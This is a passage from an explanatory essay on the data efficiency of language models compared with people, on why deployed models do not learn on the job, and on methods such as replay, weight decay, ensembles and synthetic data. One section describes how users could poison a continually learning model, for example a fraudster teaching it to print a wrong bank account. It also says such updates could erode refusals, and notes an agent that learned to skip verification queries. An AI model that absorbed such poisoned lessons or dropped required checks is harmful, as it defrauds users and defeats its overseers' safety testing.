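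The neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone gives more weight to the objectives that guide the brain's learning. On Patel's podcast, he argued that the most important thing evolution produced was a set of loss functions. Pain, hunger, curiosity and an interest in other people's reactions would direct a child's learning, whereas pretraining gives a model the same task for every token. This idea avoids the objection that the genome is too small to hold trained weights, because a few drives might take up very little space. It could also explain how people learn so much without becoming good at predicting text.

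There is some evidence from video games that extra rewards can help programs learn. Programs that are also rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations have learned games in which points are too rare to learn from alone. But nobody has measured how much less data a language model would need with such rewards. Byrnes has written extensively about the brain's reward functions, and he apparently thinks they explain only a small part of the gap.

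Frank suggests that inborn expectations, perhaps built into the wiring of a newborn's brain, could also speed up learning considerably. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion similarly argues that compact biases steer the brain towards useful structures early on, while a language model has to discover those structures from data. Both ideas are plausible, but neither source estimates how large the effect is.

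In principle, letting a learner choose its own examples can reduce the number it needs far more than making it larger can. Suppose someone has to find a threshold between one and a million, and learns after each guess whether it was too high or too low. If they always guess the middle of the remaining range, they need about 20 guesses. If they guess randomly from the whole range, they usually need hundreds of thousands to find the exact threshold. Pretraining resembles random guessing because the model reads whatever comes next, even if it already knows it, whereas people can ask about what confuses them.

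Gwern accepts that this could explain the whole gap in theory, but doubts that it does, because children often explore almost at random and watch the same video hundreds of times. This is a fair objection to the idea that children choose their lessons optimally, but a weaker one to the framework of Rowland and colleagues, which requires only that a child hears a toy's name while focused on the toy. Rewatching a video may also be less wasteful than it looks, since a toddler probably misses most of it the first time. But even if an explanation based on attention is plausible, we can't infer from it whether attention reduces the data needed by a factor of two or a thousand.

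People can also learn from things that never happened. An employee who sends an invoice without a purchase-order number can imagine the customer rejecting it, and correct the next one before anyone complains. This requires a world model, which is a learned simulator of an environment that a system can use to plan or practise. Language models learn a good deal about how the world behaves, but standard reinforcement learning doesn't have them practise in a simulator built from that knowledge. Game-playing programs that practise this way need far less real play, so the lack of a world model is one of the better-supported explanations for the gap with humans in games and robotics.

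The lack of a world model explains less about coding and mathematics, where the laboratory can run the program or check the answer directly. That is cheaper and more accurate than imagining the result. A world model would matter more for the wholesaler, who cannot rerun an interaction with a customer. But it would have to predict how accountants and customers behave, and nobody has shown that a system can learn such a broad simulator from little data.

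### A missing algorithm or missing parts

Byrnes believes that these differences are related and that the brain runs a different kind of algorithm. He points out that brains keep learning throughout life, plan with learned models of the world, and don't learn by directly copying outputs, as language models do in pretraining. He adds that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. He grants that it is consistent to view the brain as a language model with 100 trillion weights, but he thinks this view is wrong. He guesses that the right algorithm could be trained to human-level intelligence, and run, on a single gaming graphics card. If he is right, this undiscovered algorithm would need far less data and computation than language models do.

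The LessWrong essay that compared children's sensory data with training text takes the opposite view. Its author thinks most of the gap comes from prior knowledge and unequal comparisons, and that known methods can close most of the rest: larger models, world models, better rewards, synthetic data and repeated practice on old experience. The author thinks some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but that they would probably look familiar. Because the known methods mostly save data by using more computation on each example, the author expects training to need at least a thousand times more computation than Byrnes's single card could provide.

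Both sides agree that today's language models lack reinforcement learning with a world model. They disagree about whether combining the two is mainly a matter of engineering and money. The evidence that known methods are enough comes largely from games, where the rules are fixed and the score is clear. Byrnes's argument about driving applies here too. If these methods were enough, someone would probably have built a general learner from them already. But laboratories have had plenty of cheap text and, until recently, little reason to use less of it, so the lack of such a learner is weak evidence that the methods are insufficient.

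Patel sees the money spent on expert examples as further evidence that an algorithm is missing. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who concludes from this spending that models "still lack the critical core of learning". The spending shows that current models do not learn these skills on their own, but fixing this may not require a new discovery. A laboratory would also buy these examples if it knew how to build a more efficient learner but found it too expensive to train.

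Gwern thinks people generalise well because their brains are vastly oversized for the data they receive and forget most of the details. A language model can memorise a page after training on it once, whereas a person usually keeps only the gist. He suggests training models with trillions of weights on small, varied datasets, using unusually large weight changes and strong penalties for memorising. This would keep the familiar kind of network but train it under conditions not covered by the data behind the existing formulas.

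He calls the proposal speculative, and a participant in the discussion complained that no laboratory had taken steps towards such a training run. If it worked, model size would matter much more than the Chinchilla law implies. A failure would be harder to interpret. Gwern expects these models to perform badly until near the end of training, so a developer who gave up might have stopped too soon.

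## Why released models do not learn on the job

If a laboratory let the wholesaler's model learn from the accountant anyway, by updating its weights every night, the model would soon get worse at things it used to do well.

### How one lesson damages another

A toy model with two weights shows why. It calculates the number of lines an invoice needs as w₁, plus w₂ if the invoice is for the one customer who wants freight listed separately. After training on ordinary invoices, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, so the model gives every invoice one line. This is wrong only for that customer, whose invoices need two.

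The model now trains on the accountant's correction. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Changing either weight would have the same effect on this invoice's line count, so both rise by 0.5. The customer's invoice correctly gets two lines, but ordinary invoices get 1.5.

Raising w₂ to 1 and leaving w₁ unchanged would have worked for everyone. The update did not produce these values because it was based only on the correction, which contained no ordinary invoice. Large models have the same problem on a larger scale because many of the weights that would handle freight also help produce everything else the model writes.

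Researchers call the ability to keep old skills *stability* and the ability to learn new ones *plasticity*. The two often trade off against each other. An update half as large would have done half the damage to ordinary invoices but would have left the freight customer with 1.5 lines.

This trade-off is avoidable, though. If the toy model trained on an ordinary invoice alongside the correction, repeated updates would take both weights to 1. Mixing old kinds of examples into new training is called replay. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. When they had the model generate examples of the old tasks and mixed these into the training, the forgetting disappeared.

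Replay only works if the model has room for both skills. A toy model with a single weight cannot give one customer two lines and everyone else one. Marek and colleagues found that a small model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while one pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve without getting worse at English. Since developers now favour small models trained on a lot of text, the models a small firm can most easily afford may have the least room for the firm's rules.

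Large models seem to forget less in practice than many experiments suggest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 30 cases of further training that reflect common practice. It counted the questions each model answered correctly before the training and incorrectly afterwards, because in an average score the gain of one fact can offset the loss of another. After correcting for lucky guesses, it found mostly low to moderate forgetting, and usually less in larger models. Some of the damage was to behaviour more than knowledge. For example, a model trained further on code might answer a question about a US president and then add a block of code.

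This is encouraging, but those developers chose their data carefully and trained in a few large runs, so we can infer little from their results about how a year of nightly updates from one firm would affect a model.

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a model with 3 billion weights new tasks either from worked answers or by reinforcement learning. At the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the old abilities. They attribute this to reinforcement learning training on the model's own attempts, which mostly makes some of its existing answers more likely, whereas worked answers can move the model far from its earlier behaviour. In their language-model experiments, the size of this shift on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing*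 (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but a weaker link between forgetting and the shift, with a correlation of 0.52, which would account for only about 27% of the variation.

The method that causes the least forgetting is awkward for the wholesaler because it normally needs many attempts at each task and a program to check them.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its plasticity, which means it becomes worse at learning new tasks, whether or not it remembers old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. In an earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy fell from 89% on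 an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model.

The researchers saw the same thing in a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. It improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though its surroundings never changed. Most of the network's units had become almost inactive. Dohare and colleagues prevented this by repeatedly resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values, so the decline doesn't appear to be unavoidable in neural networks.

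These networks were small and none of them handled language. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens each time. At intervals they tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually became slower at it, though the effect was fairly small and began later in larger models. They fitted this formula to the onset:

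T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. For a billion weights, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly agrees with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which found that models of about that size performed worse after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained on more than 2 trillion tokens.

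For a model the size of Olmo 3, the formula gives about 32 trillion tokens, almost six times as many as Olmo's pretraining used. This estimate could be far off, because it extrapolates to a model 100 times larger than any in the study. But even if it were ten times too high, the accountant's 100,000 tokens a month would be negligible in comparison. Loss of plasticity looks like a bigger concern for a shared model that keeps learning from millions of users than for one firm's copy.

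### What one correction teaches

If the engineers solved forgetting, the model would still have very little to learn from. Olmo's reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. The wholesaler sends each invoice only once, so the group would have one member, the difference would always be zero, and the model would learn nothing whether or not the customer paid. Some newer systems are designed for single attempts. *CLaaS* (2026), for example, describes one that stores each attempt and trains on it repeatedly.

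A written correction contains more information than a payment, but it is often ambiguous. If the accountant writes "put freight on its own line", the rule might apply to this customer, to all foreign customers or to every heavy order. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single user reply to a chatbot may imply several changes that apply in different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. A new employee can ask what the accountant meant, or make a sensible guess from what they know about the business, but a model update applies the correction at some scope without anyone checking which was intended.

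Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that training the model to predict the whole session, the simplest approach, would give it the wrong target. People get better at a job by keeping a handful of insights from each day, and reciting the day's transcript would not help them much.

Training harder on the same correction does little to solve the problem either. With large steps, the model learns quickly but forgets more. According to Marek and colleagues, smaller steps require proportionally more of them, so the model has to go over the same sentence many more times. Repetition also did not teach Han and McClelland's models to reverse their chess facts.

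*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning in the weights with learning in context. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 109 tasks from four environments, such as fixing bugs in one software library or repairing queries to one database. The model attempted each task in batches of 16, and its score counted only attempts made before it could learn from that task. One version updated its weights by reinforcement learning, another kept records of successful attempts in its context, and a third did both.

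| Environment | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| File management | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Updating the weights raised scores by an average of 8 points, compared with 21 for learning in context. The 8-point gain probably overstates what weight updates could do for the wholesaler, because a firm can't supply 16 attempts at the same invoice with an automatic grade for each. Weight updates did slightly better than context only on the database, which had twice as many tasks as any other environment. They may do better over longer periods, but one environment is weak evidence for that.

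### One copy of the weights for everyone

The next obstacle is the cost of running a separate model for each customer. To produce a token, chips must read the model's weights from memory. For a single user, this often takes longer than the arithmetic, so providers process many users' requests together and read the weights once for all of them.

The weights of Llama 3 70B occupy 140 gigabytes. If 64 users share a batch, the chips read those weights once to produce 64 tokens, one for each user. If each user had personal weights, the chips would have to hold and read 64 copies, or about 9 terabytes, to produce the same 64 tokens. The provider would also have to pay for the training that keeps each copy up to date.

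The obstacle is economic, and some customers could afford to overcome it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that companies already pay more than $200,000 for a senior engineer, so a large company might pay for a private model that knew its code and procedures. The wholesaler probably would not, since its copy would sit idle between invoices. The essay predicts that weight updates will appear first where many users can share them.

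### A tested model that changes afterwards

Before release, a developer tests whether a model gives dangerous instructions, leaks private data or makes up facts. The results apply to the particular set of weights tested. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi as warning that if a model keeps learning, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore".

Learning on the job could make a model less safe through changes that look harmless. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that a model might learn to classify some request differently and stop refusing it, even if it had refused reliably before. There is also a commercial worry. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI systems at IBM, says customers trust static weights because "If it worked yesterday, it should work today", whereas a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different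 users.

Users could also teach the model bad behaviour on purpose. For example, a fraudster posing as the accountant could teach the wholesaler's model to print the wrong bank account on invoices. If the model kept its lessons in a file, the real accountant could find the change and delete it. But nobody can read a bank account number out of billions of weights, so the firm might discover the change only when payments stopped arriving. Transformer adds that with enough updates, even well-meaning users would probably make a model forget its original training.

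A new note or retrieved document can make even a model with frozen weights behave in ways that no test covered, but deleting it brings back the model the developer tested. If the model instead learned by updating its weights, the developer could restore an old copy, but this would also erase every useful lesson learned since that copy was made.

Testing each update before deploying it would help. But if 10,000 firms each updated their own weights nightly, the developer would have 10,000 new models to test every night. Automated checks might cover that many, but teams of people looking for new ways to misuse a model could not.

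### The price of keeping everything in context

Companies mostly avoid these obstacles by keeping the weights fixed and including more information in the model's input. The simplest way to do this is with a longer context window, whose main drawback is the extra memory it needs.

Patel's storage figures for Llama 3 70B follow from the model's design. It has 80 layers, and for each token in its context every layer stores two lists of 1,024 numbers at 2 bytes each:

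80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes

The weights are 70 billion numbers of 16 bits each, and the model trained on 15 trillion tokens:

(70 billion × 16 bits) ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

Converted to bits, the first figure is about 2.6 million, which is 35 million times the second.

At this rate, a context of about 430,000 tokens, or just over four months of the accountant's corrections, takes up as much memory as the model's weights. The firm shares the weights with other customers but could not share that memory. A full context therefore brings back much of the serving cost that frozen weights were supposed to avoid.

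The ratio overstates how hard it is to keep a record. The text of a year's corrections would fit in a few megabytes, and the provider could store it cheaply and have the model read it again at the start of each session. Keeping all of that text available to the model at once takes up the memory. The weights also retain less than their size suggests. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, which would leave only 0.01 to 0.02 bits per training token. Training discards nearly everything specific about a text, and Patel thinks this compression helps a learner generalise.

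Models also use long contexts imperfectly. Patel quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that performance may degrade when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones.

Records of past tasks in the context can also encourage bad habits. In the database tasks, Mirtaheri and colleagues found that the model increasingly submitted its repair without first running a query to check the data. It had apparently learned from the records how such tasks usually go, and skipped steps that the current task still required. Adding weight updates largely restored the checking. The record-keeping method with the best average also stopped adding records once its space was full, so it could not have kept learning for a year.

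### Searching, note-taking and small add-ons

Retrieval keeps documents outside the model and inserts only the relevant ones into the context. It can draw on years of material, but the search has to find the right document. When the wholesaler's model prepares a credit note, a search for the customer's name may return the contract but miss an old email explaining which date credit notes should carry. The new request contains no sign that such a rule exists.

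Written notes reduce this problem by collecting the lessons in one place, but rewriting the notes can also cause forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of adapting Qwen3-8B, another small open model. One of them, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions. It improved performance on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after GEPA was next applied to biology.

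The researchers also tested the methods on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, apparently because the new instructions interfered with those answers. Stronger models may handle their notes better, and notes do help with some work. For example, a written playbook raised a larger model's success on three-step tasks in a copy of Gmail from 32.4% to 46.5%.

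Patel doubts that notes can pass on skills. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner write down what went wrong and hand the page to the next beginner. The comparison is persuasive for skills that depend on practice or judgement, such as sensing which late payer will respond to a phone call, but less persuasive for the freight rule, which can be stated in one sentence.

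LoRA, the add-on method Han and McClelland used, comes closest to real weight updates. It adds a small correction to some of the tables of numbers that hold the model's original weights. For a table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a typical correction consists of two thin tables, one with 32 columns and the other with 32 rows. Together they hold about 524,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original 67 million. A provider can therefore keep one shared model in memory, add each firm's correction as needed, and remove it if something goes wrong.

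This makes personal weights much cheaper and easier to reverse, but it does not prevent forgetting while the correction is in use. When Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but would struggle to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. The wholesaler needs only a few small changes, so the add-on's size may not be a problem, but the wholesaler would still have to train it from one accountant's corrections.

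## Methods that get more learning from the same data

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only about 3%. If that continues, laboratories will have a growing reason to use extra computation to reduce the amount of text they need. Researchers have tried several methods, and most increase computation by a larger factor than they reduce the data needed.

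### Reading the same text again

The simplest method is to train on the same data more than once. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 3 billion weights each, one on 400 billion different tokens and the other on 200 billion tokens twice. Their average scores on six question-answering benchmarks were 53.65% and 53.57%, though scores on individual benchmarks differed by up to five points. In earlier work, up to four passes over the same data also did almost as well as training on the same total amount of fresh text.

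Four passes over a dataset can therefore work almost as well as one pass over four times as much data. Both take four times as much computation as a single pass over the original dataset. Further passes bring diminishing returns. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* also reports that adding computer code lets developers scale up by another factor of two, although this adds data rather than making better use of the same data.

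Training a model on the same text too many times makes it worse. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, about the number of words Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood. After enough passes, the models began to memorise the text and predicted new text less well. Larger models were more prone to this. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

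A recent formula adds this damage to the Chinchilla law. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that it fitted their training runs better than the alternatives:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes. With a single pass, the last term is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. More passes shrink the data term but increase the last term, which is larger for bigger models and smaller corpora.

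### A heavier penalty and several models

Weight decay counters memorisation by shrinking every weight slightly towards zero at each update. A weight then stays large only if the training text repeatedly reinforces it, as common patterns in the language do and the quirks of a single page mostly don't.

Kim and colleagues found that the usual weight decay setting of 0.1 was far too weak for repeated text. The best setting for their larger models was 3.2, about 30 times stronger, and with it performance kept improving as models grew. Their model with 1.4 billion weights did as well as the standard recipe would have with 2.09 times as much data. Extrapolating to an infinitely large model raised that multiple only to 2.29.

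They got more from training several models separately on the same text and combining their predictions. The models in such an ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they read the text. With K models, the combined probability of a text x is

P(x) ∝ exp[(1/K) × Σ log Pₖ(x)]

where Pₖ is the probability from the k-th model. Three models with 300 million weights each did better than the estimate for a single model of infinite size. One theory is that a single model tends to settle for one of several clues that would each do the job, while separately trained models settle for different ones. This may explain why the ensembles worked best when each member overfitted a little, with twice as many passes and half the weight decay that suited a lone model.

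An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion weights each cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. The researchers' headline figure of 5.17 is extrapolated to infinitely many models of infinite size. Gwern claims that researchers have used methods of this kind to cut data needs about tenfold, which is two to three times higher than these figures.

The computation needed is large. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If each of the five models makes 16 passes, as the researchers' rule of thumb implies, the ensemble takes

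6 × 1.4 billion × 200 million × 16 × 5 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations

At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per weight, the same computation would train a model with about a billion weights on 21 billion fresh tokens. The developer cuts the data needed by a factor of 3.75, but uses enough computation to train on 100 times as much. No developer would do this while fresh text was available. But if computation grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes little more than three years.

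An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, because every member processes every request. Kim and colleagues avoided most of that compute by having an ensemble of eight models generate new text, then training a single model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The single model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of its advantage.

The same paper reports a much larger data saving, a factor of 17.5, from further training of a Llama model on mathematical text. A combination of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. However, the researchers improved the training settings for the eight models and kept the original settings for the 73-billion-token model. On the 4 billion tokens, just updating the weights after smaller batches of text raised the average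 from 30.6% to 34.5%, more than a third of the total gain to 40.6%. Some of the 17.5-fold saving therefore comes from the baseline's poorly tuned settings. Even 4 billion tokens is 40,000 times what the wholesaler's accountant writes in a month.

Two papers from 2026 refine these methods. In one, Baron and colleagues found that an earlier recipe for training on repeated data gave worse results once the computing budget passed about 10¹⁹ operations, if its settings stayed fixed. They fitted formulas for how the settings should change with model size, the amount of text and the number of passes, and added ensembles. On 100 million tokens, this lowered the loss from 3.35 to 3.27 with the same computation, and to just under 3.20 with ten times as much. The drop from 3.35 to just under 3.20 is equivalent to choosing among about 24 equally likely tokens instead of 28.

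Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models to predict the next token from both the intact text and a copy with random tokens hidden, which made it harder to rely on memorised details. Adding this to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. Each batch of text goes through the model twice, which roughly doubles the computation per step.

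In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, entrants apply ideas like these to corpora of at most 100 million words, about as many as a 12-year-old has heard. The winning entry in 2024 also combined ordinary next-token prediction with filling in missing words. The organisers found that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher, so extra computation seems to help even with this little data.

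These savings may not grow with the amount of data. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to each recipe's results. All three curves had nearly the same exponent, between 0.23 and 0.24. If that is right, heavy weight decay and ensembles would save data by the same factor at every scale, and would not put models on the "different scaling curve" that Patel attributes to people. The fits are noisy, though, and the largest corpus was thousands of times smaller than Olmo 3's.

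### Writing new documents from old ones

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately. A corpus may contain a paper that introduces an algorithm and a program that implements it, but the training objective does not require the model to connect them. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method from Yang and colleagues, turns such connections into extra training text.

Developers first use a small existing model to convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, then search for pairs of documents with similar lists. They take a language model already trained on the corpus and train it further to write one document of a pair, d₂, when given the other, d₁, by maximising log P(d₂ | d₁). They then use this model to write new documents based on those in the corpus, and train a fresh model from scratch on the old and new text together.

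*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same method, attributes the variety of the new text to the range of original documents and the randomness in the model's responses. For instance, the model turned a forum post listing coffeehouses in San Diego into an essay about espresso machines and beans. The model does more than paraphrase, but it also makes things up. An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the new documents in a smaller experiment and 8.7% in a larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

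In the smaller experiment, three models with 3 billion weights each trained on 200 billion tokens, counting repeats. The first trained on 10 billion real tokens 20 times. The second trained on the same tokens 12.5 times, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens once. The third trained on 200 billion different real tokens, to show the effect of 20 times as much data. Average accuracy on the question-answering benchmarks was 47.7% for the first model. Synthetic documents added 2.3 points and the extra real data added 5.5, so the synthetic documents gave 42% of the gain from the extra real data. In the larger experiment, with 50 billion real tokens and a trillion processed, they gave 48%, but the comparison model had only about ten times as much real data. The abstract's figure of up to 60% presumably comes from a model with 6 billion weights.

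Yang and colleagues note that benchmark scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. On that assumption, recovering 42% of the gain from 20 times as much data is equivalent to having about 3.5 times as much data (20^0.42), far less than 8.4 times (42% of 20). The same calculation gives about 3 for the larger experiment, and would give about 6 for a recovery of 60% from 20 times as much data.

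The three runs processed the same number of tokens, but this comparison leaves out the computation used to make the synthetic text. Developers have to pair documents and generate billions of tokens, and they need a pretrained model before they can start, which takes at least one extra training run if they don't already have one. The model that pairs the documents also learned from outside data, although Yang and colleagues expect that the main model could do the pairing instead.

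Yang and colleagues think the method works because language models are bad at making such connections themselves. They cite the failure on reversed statements, which Han and McClelland also found, as an example. Writing out the missing connections as text gets around this weakness, but the model gets no better at making connections from the next document it reads.

### Learning from patterns without meaning

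A model may also need less text if it first trains on other data. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on grids of changing cells, a generalisation of John Conway's *Game of Life*. Each grid is 12 cells by 12, and each cell is in one of ten states. At every step, a tiny neural network with random weights computes each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Each sequence of grids uses a different random network, so it follows a rule the model has never seen.

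Many random rules produce repetitive patterns, so the researchers compressed each sequence with an ordinary file-compression program and kept only those that still took up more than half their original size. They turned every block of four cells into a token and trained a model to predict the next token. To do this well, the model must work out the hidden rule from the earlier grids and apply it.

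After training on 164 million of these tokens, the models went through ordinary pretraining. They reached the final performance of models that had not trained on the grids using 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens, including the grid tokens. The largest test, which used a model with 3 billion weights and 98 billion tokens of text, showed the 1.6 times reduction. Training on the grids first also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text, almost ten times as many.

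Unlike the other methods, this one also saves computation. The practice added less than 0.2% to the number of tokens in the largest test, and the model then needed less text. Benchmark gains varied. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. The score on a broad set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts, rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

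Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, the parts of the model that control how earlier tokens influence each prediction. Resetting these layers to random values after the practice removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part. The benefit gives some support to the idea that compact inborn biases could speed up human learning, since the program that generates the grids is very short and contains no facts about the world. But a factor of 1.6 is small compared with the gap between models and humans, and nobody has reported whether it holds in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

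### Practice inside a learned simulator

The largest data savings come from games, where a program can learn a world model and practise in it. EfficientZero V2, released in 2024, learns a model that predicts what will follow each possible action. Before it acts, it simulates a handful of actions in this model, using more steps on the promising ones. It also reanalyses old experience with its improved model and learns from that experience again.

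A standard test allows 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of a set of Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1, EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43. Its median was 1.29, so very high scores in some games pulled up the average. It still does badly in games where points are rare and take long exploration to find, and where people's prior knowledge gives them an advantage.

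Finding diamonds in the game Minecraft takes thousands of actions in the right order. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to do it without ever playing the game. It learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of video from paid players, along with their mouse and keyboard actions, and then practised by reinforcement learning entirely inside its simulator. It did better than earlier programs that had learned by imitating 100 times as much recorded play. In another test, it had the actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours and still learned most of what it needed to predict their effects. This is promising for robotics, where video is plentiful but records of the actions behind it are scarce.

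Still, 2,500 hours is about five months of waking life, and most people who take up Minecraft probably find diamonds much sooner.

Whether these programs are data-efficient depends on whether simulated play counts as data. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel points out that the original EfficientZero played dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one. Byrnes thinks such practice should count when comparing machines with people, for the reasons he gave about AlphaZero's games against itself. He accepts that these methods are useful to a developer with plenty of computation and little data, but thinks they are irrelevant to a comparison with brains. He takes the same view of training on the same text four times.

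One could reply that people also rehearse, perhaps unconsciously and much faster than real time, so the brain's imagined practice should be counted too. Byrnes finds this implausible. His objection seems right if the question is whether machines have a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. It matters much less to a company that pays for every hour a robot spends in a real warehouse, because imagined hours cost it only electricity and chips.

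For language models, building the simulator is still the harder problem. No one has measured how much data a world model would save in language, so the estimates below exclude any such savings.

### What the savings add up to

| Method | Data saved | Cost in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the text | Almost 4 times | Same as reading fresh text |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75 times measured, 5.2 extrapolated | Enough to read about 100 times as much text |
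| Gaps in the input (Xu and colleagues) | 1.3 times | About double per step |
| Synthetic documents (Yang and colleagues) | About 3 to 3.5 times, possibly 6 | At least one extra training run, plus the writing |
| Practice on grids (Lee and colleagues) | 1.3 to 1.6 times | Less than without it |

Multiplying 4, 5.2, 1.3, 3.5 and 1.6 gives a combined saving of about 150-fold. This would reduce Olmo 3's ratio of training tokens to human words from 27,000 to about 180, and the ratio for a corpus of 40 trillion tokens from 200,000 to about 1,300.

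The Chinchilla law suggests that a larger model would reduce these ratios further, though there are good reasons to doubt the resulting estimate. By this law, an infinitely large model could match Olmo 3 with 15 to 27 times less data. Including that factor would bring Olmo's ratio down to around 10, so known methods and unlimited computation would nearly close the gap in words for a model like Olmo.

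Several of these methods fix the same fault, so their gains overlap. Xu and colleagues give the clearest example, using diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. Earlier studies had found that these models beat ordinary ones when data was scarce. With the usual weak weight decay, the diffusion model did have a lower loss, at 3.60 compared with 3.88. But strong weight decay alone brought the ordinary model down to 3.42. If the two gains had added up, a diffusion model with strong weight decay would have reached 3.14, but it reached only 3.48. Since 3.48 is an upper bound on its true loss, the two kinds of model were about equally good, and most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from comparing it with a badly tuned ordinary model.

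Synthetic documents probably also overlap with ensembles. Yang and colleagues describe their method as a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from text that a similar model wrote. Kim and colleagues found that self-distillation improves a model too, and cite a theory that it works as a hidden form of ensembling. Nobody appears to have tested the two methods together.

Adding a further saving for larger models is even less reliable. The Chinchilla law describes a single pass over fresh text, and larger models overfit repeated text more easily. Strong weight decay prevents this overfitting, so part of the saving that Kim and colleagues measured already comes from model size. Multiplying that saving by the law's factor would count the benefit of size twice.

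The methods also differ in how much text they need to work at all. Yang and colleagues say that theirs cannot be scaled down, because a model trained on too little text may not write coherently enough to produce useful documents. Their smallest corpus had 10 billion tokens, about 50 times the 200 million words a person takes in by adulthood. A developer trying to match a person using only that many words could not use this method, at least in its present form.

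The safest estimate multiplies only the saving from repetition and the measured saving from ensembles, because Kim and colleagues compared their ensemble with a baseline that already repeated its text. The result is 4 × 3.75, or a factor of 15, which lowers Olmo's ratio to about 1,800. The true combined saving is probably higher, because practice on grids seems to work differently from the other methods, but no experiment yet supports a figure close to 150.

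## Methods that let a released model keep learning

The methods above help a laboratory before it releases a model. For the wholesaler's model to retain Monday's corrections, something inside it has to change after release, and the proposals differ mainly in what they change. Some add a small memory that trains itself as the model reads, or let some layers change faster than others. Others keep the usual design and aim to improve how a finished session becomes a weight update.

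### A memory that trains while the model reads

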